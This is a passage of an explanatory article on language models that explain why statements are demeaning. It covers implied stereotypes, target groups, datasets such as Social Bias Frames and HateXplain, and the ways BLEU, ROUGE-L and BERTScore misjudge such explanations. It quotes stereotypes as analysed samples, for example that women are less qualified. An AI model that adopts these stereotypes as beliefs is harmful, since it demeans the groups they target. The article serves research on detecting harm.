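# Explaining why a statement is harmful: models that spell out implied meaning, target group and effects, and how their explanations are evaluated

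## What it means to explain why a statement is harmful

Most people who hear the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" infer that women are less qualified, though the speaker has not said so. Software that screens online posts for abuse usually only labels such a sentence harmful or harmless. Since 2019, researchers have also trained language models to spell out which group the sentence is about, what it implies about that group, and sometimes what the speaker wanted or how the people concerned may react. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which presented the first large dataset of implied stereotypes, used the hiring sentence as its example.

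### From what a speaker says to what a listener infers

The inference in the hiring sentence depends on the word "to". Lowering standards *to* hire more women makes sense only if the present standards keep women out, and the most obvious reason they would is that too few women meet them. This leads the listener to a belief about women in general, whichever policy the speaker favours. "We should lower our standards to hire more women" implies the same thing. A listener could instead suppose that the standards are unfair to women, so most listeners will draw the inference, but not all.

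Sap and colleagues call this kind of meaning an implicature. A listener works it out from the words, the situation and shared background knowledge, and the speaker can later deny having meant it. Here the implied statement is "Women are less qualified". This is a stereotype, a general belief about a social group that people apply to its members regardless of the facts about each person. Women are the target group, meaning the social or demographic group that a statement refers to or demeans.

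Explicit hate speech attacks a group openly, with slurs, threats or direct insults. Implicit hate speech demeans a group by implication, without slurs or open attacks. The hiring sentence is a mild case of the implicit kind, and many people would sooner call it biased than hateful. Researchers use such labels loosely. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) complain in *Redefining Toxicity* that "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" are attached to effectively the same data. Their example of harm in neutral words is "Women, back to the kitchen!", which a filter based on a list of bad words would miss.

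An example from Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022), in *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, shows more clearly how much the listener has to infer. An elderly neighbour tells a girl, "Your piano playing has really improved lately!" Taken literally, this is a compliment. But the neighbour can know about the improvement only by hearing the piano, hearing it may mean that it is too loud, and playing too loudly is inconsiderate. Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write chains like this one, in which each step restates the remark a little more openly, sometimes drawing on common knowledge, until it becomes a plain insult. The 1,050 chains that passed their checks average almost five steps.

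One remark can also be read as several different insults. When one person mentions going to a book club every week and another replies "Some places with free food, right?", the first may take this to mean that they are poor, fat, or unsophisticated. This makes explanations hard to score fairly, because a model can give one reasonable reading and lose marks when the reference answer gives another.

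Statements also differ in the kind of information they leave out. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comments whose intent is visible on the surface, comments that allude to a person or event, and comments that depend on the situation. An example of the third type is "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which might be praise or mockery, and looking up facts would not settle which.

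### A label, highlighted words and a sentence

Suppose a system labels the hiring sentence "toxic". A moderator who sees the label can't tell whether the classifier detected the implication or reacted to the word "women", which appears in a lot of abusive posts. If the person who wrote the sentence thinks the label is wrong, they have no specific claim to dispute. Sap and colleagues object on their project's web page that many detection tools give only yes/no decisions like this, without explanation.

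A system can also highlight the words behind its decision. The standard dataset for this is *HateXplain* (2020), by Mathew and colleagues, which contains posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Annotators, the people who label examples for a dataset, marked whether each post was hateful, offensive or normal, which community it targeted, and which words justified their decision. An average post has 23.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which annotators highlighted about 5.5. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for keywords from a lexicon, so the dataset leans towards posts that contain an identifiable offensive word. Highlighting works well enough for those posts, since the reader already knows what a slur means.

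In the hiring sentence, an annotator would probably highlight "lower our standards" and "women", neither of which is objectionable. The sentence implies that women are less qualified but never states it, so the highlighted words don't contain that belief. The highlights make sense only to readers who have already drawn the inference. The *HateXplain* label for the target community helps identify who is demeaned, but not how.

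People find implicit statements harder to highlight than explicit ones. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label each of 10,000 Persian tweets and mark the shortest stretch of text that justified a hate label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate. The guidelines partly allowed for this difficulty by having annotators mark the whole clause when no single word or figure of speech expressed the hostility.

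A free-text explanation states, in one or more sentences written by a person or a model, why a statement is or is not harmful. For the hiring sentence, it might read: "This implies that women are less qualified, because it assumes that hiring more of them would require lower standards." The moderator can check this explanation against the sentence, and its author can dispute it. Unlike a highlight, which can only pick out words in the sentence, a free-text explanation written by a model can invent an implication that no listener would draw.

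### What an explanation may state

Systems differ considerably in how much their explanations cover. The core elements are the target group and the implied statement, but many systems also describe the speaker's intent. Intent is hard to know in the hiring example, where the speaker may want to keep women out, or may sincerely worry about quality and never have examined the assumption. Sap and colleagues treat intent to offend as separate from offensiveness for this reason.

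Power dynamics are the difference in social standing between the speaker and the listener or target group. A manager who says the hiring sentence in a meeting has more power than a candidate who overhears it, because the manager helps decide who gets a job. Many listeners would take the same words differently if a woman on the hiring committee said them.

Finally, an explanation may describe emotional and cognitive reactions, including what the targeted people may feel, conclude or do. A woman who joined the company last month might feel humiliated and conclude that her colleagues think she was hired under a lower standard. Berezin and colleagues go furthest in this direction, defining toxicity by the stress that a message causes when it breaks the norms of the setting. Under this definition, a flirtatious joke meant kindly can count as toxic, while a profane message in Chinese scores low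 if the recipient can't read Chinese. If harm depends on who receives a statement and where, an explanation based on the sentence alone is partly guesswork.

### Training a model to explain, and asking it to

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Developers fine-tune a model that has already learned from a large body of general text by training it further on examples of one task, in this case statements paired with explanations that people wrote. Training compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token in the human explanation, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, early models from OpenAI, in this way.

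Prompting gives a model an instruction in ordinary language, such as "explain what this statement implies, and about whom", without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks for intermediate reasoning before the answer. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, write that fine-tuning needs annotated data, which is slow and expensive to produce, while the success of prompting depends heavily on the wording and examples in the prompt.

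The choice also affects evaluation. A scoring program compares a model's output with a reference explanation, usually one written by an annotator. Fine-tuning makes a model's explanations closer in length and phrasing to those in its training data. If the same annotators wrote the references, a fine-tuned model has an advantage over a prompted one even if it understands the statement no better.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

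An explanation can be good in two ways. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what drove the model's decision, and plausible to the extent that a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

For highlighted words, *HateXplain* measures both. Plausibility there is the match between the model's highlights and the annotators'. For faithfulness, one deletes the highlighted words and runs the classifier again. If *p*(full) is the probability the classifier gave its answer on the whole post and *p*(rest) the probability after the deletion, then

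comprehensiveness = *p*(full) − *p*(rest).

A large drop means that the highlighted words really did drive the decision. A companion score, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = *p*(full) − *p*(highlighted).

A small difference is better here, because it means the highlighted words were enough on their own. Mathew and colleagues found that even models that classified posts very well did not score high on these measures.

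The deletion test has no direct counterpart for free text, since the words of the explanation are not in the statement. Imagine a classifier that flags the hiring sentence only because "women" was common in the abusive posts it was trained on. When asked for a reason, the same model writes that the sentence implies women are less qualified. This is a plausible and correct reading of the sentence, but an unfaithful explanation of the model's decision. A moderator deciding about this one post mostly needs a correct reading of it. Someone checking whether the system will also flag harmless posts about women needs to know what drove the decision, and this explanation would mislead them. Comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote does not measure faithfulness.

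### How far annotators agree

People write every reference explanation and assign every label, and they disagree about implied meaning. Raw agreement percentages are a poor measure of how much they disagree. When Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a post's writer might belong to the group the post targeted, the annotators agreed 94% of the time. But only about 5% of the answers were "yes", so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 90% of posts.

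Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. Kappa is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Alpha does the same with disagreement, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, and also copes with missing answers and with graded scales on which "maybe" is closer to "yes" than "no" is. For both, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The 94% on group membership comes out at an alpha of only 0.17. Berezin and colleagues, whose annotators judged the sentiment of replies to posts, had far lower raw agreement, 67.8%, and a kappa of 0.48. (They had kept only the four most reliable of eleven annotators, which flatters the number.)

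Moderate agreement between annotators is normal in this field. Sap and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.45, and *HateXplain* has 0.46. Some of the disagreement is difference of opinion, and some is error. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 *HateXplain* test posts on which a new model had contradicted the stored label, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review the other test posts, so the rate there is unknown, but those 335 alone are about 17% of the test set. In its error analysis, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found several apparently wrong or debatable labels in Latent Hatred, a widely used collection of implicit hate speech. Error rates on implicit statements therefore include some cases in which the model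 was right.

### Implicit statements still cause detection errors

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested five classifiers, which on average recognised 89.8% of explicitly offensive statements but only 10.7% of implicitly offensive ones. Newer models do much better, though all the models in the 2026 results below date from 2025 or earlier.

Gajewska and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ToxiGen, a set of short machine-written statements about social groups in which nearly all the toxic ones are implicit. The model detected 42% of the hateful statements with a zero-shot prompt and 59% with a chain-of-thought prompt. For statements about women, it detected 45% and 59%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless statements with either prompt, so nearly all its errors were hateful statements it missed. A more elaborate system, which let the model consult a simulated expert on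 the target group, still missed "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?"

Fine-tuning does not automatically help with implicit hate. On the Persian tweets, Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 3, open models from Meta and Google, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the hateful tweets a model finds with how often the tweets it flags are hateful. Both models scored about 84 on explicit hate, but only 4.4 and 6.2 on implicit hate. The implicit scores need some caution because only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, which leaves fewer than 200 for training and around 40 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5, which they prompted without fine-tuning, missed a smaller share of the implicit cases but flagged harmless metaphors as hate.

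The most informative experiment on explanation is in *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), which compared ordinary hate speech with texts that express the same hostile position through reasonable-sounding arguments and leave the conclusion to the reader. GPT-5-mini's detection rate fell from 91.6% on the ordinary hate speech to 70.4% on the indirect texts, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 83.0% to 35.7%. Su and colleagues then gave three smaller models the same texts together with the unstated premise. On the vaguest texts, the detection rate of one of these models, Qwen3-4B, rose from 23.0% to 92.4%.

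Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to make the missing inference, which a free-text explanation is supposed to supply. This probably explains part of the gain from adding the premise. But the premise is itself an openly negative claim about a group, so a model could flag it without connecting it to the text. Human annotators who checked a sample of the vaguest texts could infer a hostile position in only 64% of them, whereas Qwen3-4B flagged 92.4% once it had the premise. Adding similar premises to harmless texts would show how much of the gain comes from the premise alone, but Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms.

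## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score an explanation

A test set may contain thousands of statements, and few research teams can pay people to read a model's explanation of each one. Instead, a program usually compares each explanation with a reference explanation, without taking the statement itself into account.

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap metrics, which count the words or word sequences that two texts share. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from automatic summarisation. BERTScore is an embedding metric, which compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model uses to represent words, so two different words can count as similar. All three normally give a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100. The examples below use the reference "women are less qualified".

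### Counting shared words: BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L

BLEU-2 starts from two precisions. The first, *p*₁, is the share of words in the model's explanation that also occur in the reference, and *p*₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. The program clips the counts, which means that each word in the reference can match only once. Without clipping, "women women women women" would have a perfect *p*₁ instead of 1/4. The score is the geometric mean of the two precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

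BLEU-2 = BP × √(*p*₁ × *p*₂).

The penalty is needed because precision alone favours very short outputs. It equals 1 if the explanation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* the number in the explanation. "Women are" has perfect precisions but only half as many words as the reference, so it scores e^(−1), or 0.37.

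In "men are less qualified", three of the four words match, and so do two of the three word pairs ("are less" and "less qualified"). The lengths are equal, so the score is √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. If no pair had matched, BLEU-2 would be 0 no matter how many single words matched, unless the program smooths the counts by adding a small amount to them. For a whole test set, standard BLEU adds up the matches over all explanations before dividing, so the test-set score is not the average of the scores for each explanation.

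ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is *L*, then

precision *P* = *L*/*c*, recall *R* = *L*/*r*, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The subsequence for "men are less qualified" is "are less qualified", so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4. Early versions of the ROUGE software gave only recall. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) explains that the summarisation contests of the time limited summary length, so nobody could raise recall by writing more. Explanations have no such limit, so papers on them usually report F1.

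| Explanation | Is it right? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| women are less qualified | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| men are less qualified | no, wrong group | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| women are less funny | no, wrong stereotype | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| women are not less qualified | no, the opposite | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| this implies that women are less qualified | yes | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| female candidates lack the skills | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

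Two of the wrong explanations get identical scores because each differs from the reference by one word and the program treats all words alike. A reader would probably consider both useless. The correct paraphrase shares no word with the reference and scores 0. Adding "not" reverses the meaning, but ROUGE-L still gives that version 0.89 because all four reference words appear in order.

Extra words also lower the score of a correct explanation. Adding "this implies that" is enough to put it below all three wrong ones. A fuller version, "This implies that women are less qualified, because it assumes that hiring more of them would require lower standards", contains the whole reference and scores only 0.19 and 0.35. Fine-tuned models gain their advantage over prompted ones here, because they learn the short phrasing of the references.

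Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, describe the same failures with opposites and paraphrases, and add a third, high scores for scrambled text. BLEU-2's use of word pairs partly protects it, but the scrambled "less qualified women are" still scores 0.82, more than any of the wrong explanations in the table.

### Matching similar words: BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduces a metric designed to recognise paraphrases. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

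BERTScore first runs both texts through BERT, a language model from Google, or a similar model. This produces one vector for each token, and the vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the token itself. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every token of the explanation. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each token keeps only its best match in the other text:

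*R* = average, over the reference tokens, of each one's highest similarity to any explanation token

*P* = average, over the explanation tokens, of each one's highest similarity to any reference token

F1 combines the two as in ROUGE-L. The table below shows the matching for the paraphrase that scored 0 above. Its numbers are invented.

| | female | candidates | lack | the | skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
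| **women** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| **are** | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| **less** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| **qualified** | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.90, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.86, which gives a recall of 0.83. The highest values in the columns are 0.90, 0.80, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.86, which gives a precision of 0.82. F1 is also 0.82. Both "are" and "less" are matched to "lack", which the method allows.

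The paraphrase now gets substantial credit, but "men are less qualified" scores well above it. Suppose "men" and "women" have a similarity of 0.92, and the three repeated words have 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97 (slightly under 1 because their context has changed). The score is then 0.96. These numbers are also invented, but the reason for the high score is general. One wrong word in four affects only a quarter of the average, and the words for two social groups tend to have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences.

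Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also offer a weighted version of BERTScore in which rare words count for more. The weight of a word is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. This could backfire for explanations of harm. If many references in a test set are about women, the word "women" gets a low weight, and naming the wrong group lowers the score even less.

This field also uses two other metrics, word mover's distance and BLEURT. Word mover's distance represents words as points in a vector space and measures the minimum total distance needed to move the words of one text onto those of the other, so a lower value is better. BLEURT is a BERT model that Google researchers trained further on human ratings to predict a rating directly from an explanation and its reference. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues warn that such trained metrics may work poorly on kinds of text not covered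 by the ratings they were trained on.

### Why raw BERTScores bunch near the top

For English, the BERTScore software uses RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, by default. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's developers, scores with this model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, so a score of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks.

The probable cause is anisotropy, meaning that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the similarity of unrelated texts at 0.4 to 0.7 for whole-sentence vectors from BERT-like models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives an extreme hypothetical example for single words. If two random words had an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of the *same* word with a similarity of 0.95 would be less alike than random words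 usually are. BERTScore also takes the highest of several similarities for each token, which raises the score further.

Baseline rescaling stretches the part of the scale that is in use. The developers paired up random sentences from a large web corpus and took the average BERTScore of these unrelated pairs as the baseline *b*. The rescaled score is

(*X* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *X* is the raw score. An unrelated pair now scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In the software's own instructions, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023), in *bert-score 0.3.13*, show an example in which F1 falls from 0.959 to 0.759. Solving for *b* gives about 0.83, which is roughly what two sentences with nothing in common would score. With that baseline, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.93 become 0.41 and 0.59.

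Rescaling doesn't change the order of the explanations, so it doesn't change the metric's correlation with human judgement either. If "men are less qualified" scored higher than the correct paraphrase before, it still does. Rescaling does change how a reader interprets the number. Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) observed in *Tox-BART* that a vague explanation from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 can keep a raw score near 0.90. The rescaled score, 0.41, would give a better idea of its quality. A paper that doesn't mention whether it rescaled its scores is hard to compare with any other.

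A single baseline also can't correct errors that vary from word to word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between BERT vectors underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments, even after accounting for words with several meanings. Explanations of harm contain many frequent words, such as "people" and "women".

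### Several references, or none

Most statements support more than one good explanation, and some datasets store several references for each statement. The hiring sentence, for example, might have two references, "women are less qualified" and "men are more qualified". How a program combines them can affect the score more than you might expect.

If the ROUGE-L scores are averaged, a model that writes "women are less qualified" gets 0.75, from 1.00 against the first reference and 0.50 against the second. "Men are less qualified", which reverses the implication, also averages 0.75 because it scores 0.75 against each reference. Taking the maximum instead gives 1.00 and 0.75, which at least ranks the correct explanation higher.

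Standard BLEU instead pools the references and counts a word or word pair as a match if it occurs in any of them. All four words and all three word pairs in "men are less qualified" occur in at least one of the two references, so this backwards explanation gets a perfect BLEU-2 of 1.00. Scoring it against each reference separately and keeping the highest score would give 0.71. Yadav and colleagues report this kind of maximum, and BERTScore's software also uses the closest reference.

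Lin recommends averaging the scores across references for summaries, where many different ones can be equally good, and taking the maximum for translations and definitions, where matching one reference is enough. Explanations of harm seem closer to the second case, since an explanation that gives one good reading shouldn't score lower for leaving out the others. But taking the maximum makes a lucky match more likely when a statement has ten references than when it has one, and a wrong explanation can get a full score by matching a single careless reference.

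Harmless statements have no implied statement, so the reference may be an empty string. The formula for recall then divides by zero, and the programmer has to choose a result. If an empty reference always counts as 1, a model that invents a stereotype for a harmless remark gets a perfect score. The BERTScore software has had two fixes to how it handles empty strings, so results may also depend on the version.

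Models do invent stereotypes in such cases. In Sap and colleagues' data, the question "Oh, you mean you're Chinese, right?" has no reference explanation, and it might express curiosity, sarcasm or disdain. Yadav and colleagues' model explained it with a stereotype about Asian people's intelligence.

A more sensible rule gives 1 when both texts are empty and 0 when only one is, but the average then mixes the ability to recognize harmless statements with the ability to explain harmful ones. For example, suppose half of 100 statements are harmless. Model A correctly writes nothing for all 50 harmless statements and averages 0.40 on the rest, for an overall score of 0.70. Model B averages 0.50 on the harmful statements but invents a stereotype for 10 of the harmless ones, so it scores 0.65. Ranking Model A first is defensible when judging the whole system, but wrong when judging the explanations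 of harmful statements. Reporting separate scores for harmless and harmful statements would avoid the confusion.

Empty texts may have affected published results. Yadav and colleagues report an average BERTScore of 78 for BART, a text-generation model from Facebook, on Social Bias Frames, well below the usual raw range. The same model averages 90 on Latent Hatred, where every statement has a reference. Scoring empty texts as zero would produce a difference like this.

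### Comparing a metric with human judgement

To find out whether a metric is any good, researchers ask people to rate some of the texts and then compare the ratings with the metric's scores. Spearman correlation does this by ranks. One ranks the texts by the metric and again by the human ratings, and takes the difference *d* between each text's two ranks. For *n* texts without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

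A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no consistent relation. Here is how it works for five of the explanations above, with an imaginary reader:

| Explanation | Rank by ROUGE-L | Rank by reader | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| women are not less qualified | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| men are less qualified | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| this implies that women are less qualified | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| the long version with "because" | 4 | 1 | 9 |
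| female candidates lack the skills | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squares add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.70. These examples are deliberately difficult for ROUGE-L, so the result doesn't show how well it usually performs. Researchers also use Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of texts the metric and the people rank in the same order.

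How well a metric agrees with human judgements can depend on whether it is ranking individual explanations or whole models. An item-level comparison tests whether the metric scores good explanations above bad ones. A system-level comparison averages each model's scores over the test set, then tests whether the metric ranks the models as people do. Averaging cancels out random errors, so a metric can rank models well even if it is mediocre at ranking individual explanations. But averaging doesn't cancel a bias that consistently favours one model, such as a bias towards outputs phrased like the references.

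Zhang, Kishore and colleagues originally tested BERTScore on translation and image captions. Their results show that a metric can match human judgement closely when comparing systems but much less closely when comparing individual items. For German-to-English translation, BERTScore's system-level Pearson correlation with human judgement was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. The item-level Kendall correlations were 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, 0.550 means that BERTScore put about 78% of pairs in the order people preferred. For Finnish to English, BERTScore's item-level correlation was 0.296, or about 65% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

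System-level correlations are also unreliable when there are few systems. Only five systems translated from Turkish to English, and on these BLEU correlated better with human judgments than BERTScore did (0.657 against 0.499). Zhang, Kishore and colleagues then created 10,000 artificial systems by picking each sentence's translation at random from one of the real ones. On these, BERTScore correlated better (0.760 against 0.586). Papers on explaining harm often compare only a handful of models, so a high system-level correlation in them would be weak evidence that a metric matches human judgment.

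Captions resemble implied statements more than translations do, because they are short and have about five references each. For twelve captioning systems, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues correlated each metric's scores with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was −0.019 for BLEU and 0.090 for ROUGE-L, so both were practically useless for this task. It was 0.888 for BERTScore's recall but only 0.322 for its F1. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues still recommend F1 in general, and Yadav and colleagues report it for explanations.

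Another test used pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which share their words but not their meaning. Each metric's result was the chance that it scores a random true paraphrase above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. BLEU got 0.527, ROUGE-L 0.536 and BERTScore 0.685. BERTScore is clearly better when word order changes the meaning, but it still makes many mistakes.

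Kané and colleagues found that BLEU correlated with human ratings of sentence similarity at 0.31 and ROUGE at 0.47. A RoBERTa model reached 0.92, though they had fine-tuned it on ratings from the same benchmark.

In *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) come closer to the present task, because their models explained why a statement is false. For "John put an elephant into the fridge", a good answer is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. They call BLEU too harsh for such explanations. Even with three references per statement, their new method scored only 3.4 out of 100 on BLEU, against 1.9 for a plain prompt. The BERTScore results were 51.5 and 48.7. Annotators comparing the two methods' explanations preferred the new method's 37% of the time and the plain prompt's 20% of the time, and called the rest ties. The new method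 therefore did better on both metrics and with annotators, but this comparison does not test whether a higher score identifies the better of two individual explanations.

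## Social Bias Frames: the first large dataset of implied stereotypes

A Social Bias Frame is a set of answers to seven questions about a post. Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) by paying crowdworkers to fill in frames for 44,671 posts, then trained GPT and GPT-2 to do the same for new posts. Later researchers, including Yadav and colleagues, used the corpus's implied statements as reference explanations, so any oddities in how annotators wrote them affect later results.

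### Seven questions about a post

Annotators answered the questions in this order:

| | Variable | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensiveness | Could anyone find the post offensive? | yes, maybe, no |
| 2 | Intent to offend | Did the writer mean to offend? | yes, probably, probably not, no |
| 3 | Lewdness | Does the post contain or allude to sexual content? | yes, maybe, no |
| 4 | Group implication | Does it offend a group, or only an individual? | group, individual |
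| 5 | Target group | Which group? | free text, with a list of suggestions |
| 6 | Implied statement | Which stereotype about the group does the post refer to or imply? | free text |
| 7 | In-group language | Might the writer belong to the group? | yes, maybe, no |

Five of the variables are categorical, while the target group and the implied statement are free text. Annotators who considered a post harmless skipped the questions about groups. The others wrote two to four stereotypes for each group they named, using short phrases like "women are ...". They were instructed not to copy from the post.

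Sap and colleagues' frame for the hiring sentence marks it as offensive, probably meant to offend, and not lewd. The target group is women, and the implied statement is that women are less qualified. In another example, someone complains that they can't pronounce the names of Korean artists. Unlike a single toxicity label, the frame for this post records both that it is offensive but not meant to offend and that it implies Koreans "have weird names".

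### Where the posts came from

Toxic posts are rare on ordinary social media (under 4% of content, by an estimate that Sap and colleagues cite), so a random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time. Sap and colleagues instead collected posts from places where they expected to find harm:

- 13,934 posts, almost a third of the corpus, come from three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes.
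- 2,011 come from an existing collection of possible microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights.
- 16,688 are tweets from three older datasets of abusive language.
- 12,039 come from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, the social network Gab, and two forums that Reddit had banned.

The microaggressions are most like the hiring sentence, and they make up only 4.5% of the posts. Many of the jokes also imply their meaning rather than state it, but they usually don't hide that they are meant to offend.

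Three annotators filled in a frame for each post. Across all posts, annotators named 1,414 different groups and wrote 32,028 different implied statements, which form 34,333 distinct pairs of group and statement. The corpus has 87,942 combinations of a post and a pair, or about 2.6 posts per pair on average, so annotators often wrote the same stereotype for different posts.

### Training a model to write a frame

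GPT and GPT-2 only predict the next token, so Sap and colleagues wrote each frame out as one sequence of tokens following the post. For the hiring sentence, the sequence would be:

1. a start marker and the post itself;
2. four labels, for not lewd, offensive, meant to offend, and about a group;
3. the target group, "women";
4. the implied statement, "women are less qualified";
5. a label for whether the writer may belong to the group, and an end marker.

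Separator tokens go between the parts. Each label is a single token that Sap and colleagues added to the model's vocabulary, with one token for yes and one for no. "Maybe" and "probably" count as yes. The order is the one the annotators followed, except that lewdness comes first.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a sequence of *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | all tokens before *w*ᵢ),

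where *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Parts of the frame that don't apply, such as the target group of a harmless post, add nothing. A post with several implied statements appears in the training data once for each of them, so the model sees several correct continuations of the same post and has to divide its probability among them.

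These models process text only from left to right, which matters for the faithfulness of their explanations. GPT-2 predicts whether the post is offensive before it generates any of the implied statement, so the written statement can't have been a step towards that label, though it may draw on the same internal computation.

At test time the model gets only the post and writes the frame. Sap and colleagues tried both greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, they generated ten frames for each post and kept the one the model scored highest.

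Either method can produce a contradictory frame, such as one in which a post is harmless but offends a group. Constrained decoding repairs such frames by recomputing the label probabilities and searching for the most probable combination that makes sense. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.55 and "about a group" a probability of 0.90. Greedy decoding picks both labels, which contradict each other. Of the combinations that make sense, "not offensive, no group" has a probability of 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055, and "offensive, about a group" has 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. The algorithm therefore changes the first label to "offensive". The full method also takes the generated text into account.

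### Naming the group and stating the implication

GPT had learned from fiction and GPT-2 from web pages. Sap and colleagues report final test results only for GPT-2:

| | Greedy decoding | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, F1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Target group, BLEU-2 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Target group, ROUGE-L | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Implied statement, BLEU-2 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| Implied statement, ROUGE-L | 46.5 | 44.9 |

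The offensiveness score combines a precision of 89.8% with a recall of 70.2%, so GPT-2 missed about three in ten offensive posts but was usually right about the ones it flagged. That precision depends on the sample's unusually high share of offensive posts. They make up about 42% of the development set, which Sap and colleagues used to choose settings. If the test set is similar and the error rates stayed the same on a feed where 4% of posts are offensive, only about a third of the flagged posts would be offensive.

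Scores are much higher for the target group than for the implied statement. Sap and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers, since there are 1,414 groups and more than twenty times as many statements. The list of suggestions also encouraged annotators to use the same names for the same groups, and the target's name often appears in the post, where the model can simply copy it. To match an implied statement, the model has to infer the meaning and also phrase it as an annotator did.

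ROUGE-L gives models some undeserved credit for naming groups. Many names on the list have the form "black folks" or "asian folks". If a model writes "black folks" where the reference has "asian folks", it has named the wrong group but still scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L because "folks" matches. It scores 0 on BLEU-2 because no word pair matches.

Which decoding method scores better also depends on the metric and the data split. On the development set, constraints raised ROUGE-L for the implied statement from 41.4 to 43.5, but on the test set they lowered it. Sampling raised BLEU-2 for the target group from 74.2 to 83.2 but nearly halved ROUGE-L, from 64.6 to 33.7. Sap and colleagues don't explain this. Both metrics count shared words, so they shouldn't diverge so far on group names, unless perhaps the programs that compute them treat empty outputs or multiple references differently.

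Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Yadav and colleagues later trained GPT-2 on the same corpus and reported 62.7 for both BLEU and ROUGE-L on implied statements, 10 and 16 points higher, respectively, than the original results. Differences in scoring could account for much of the gap.

### Stock stereotypes

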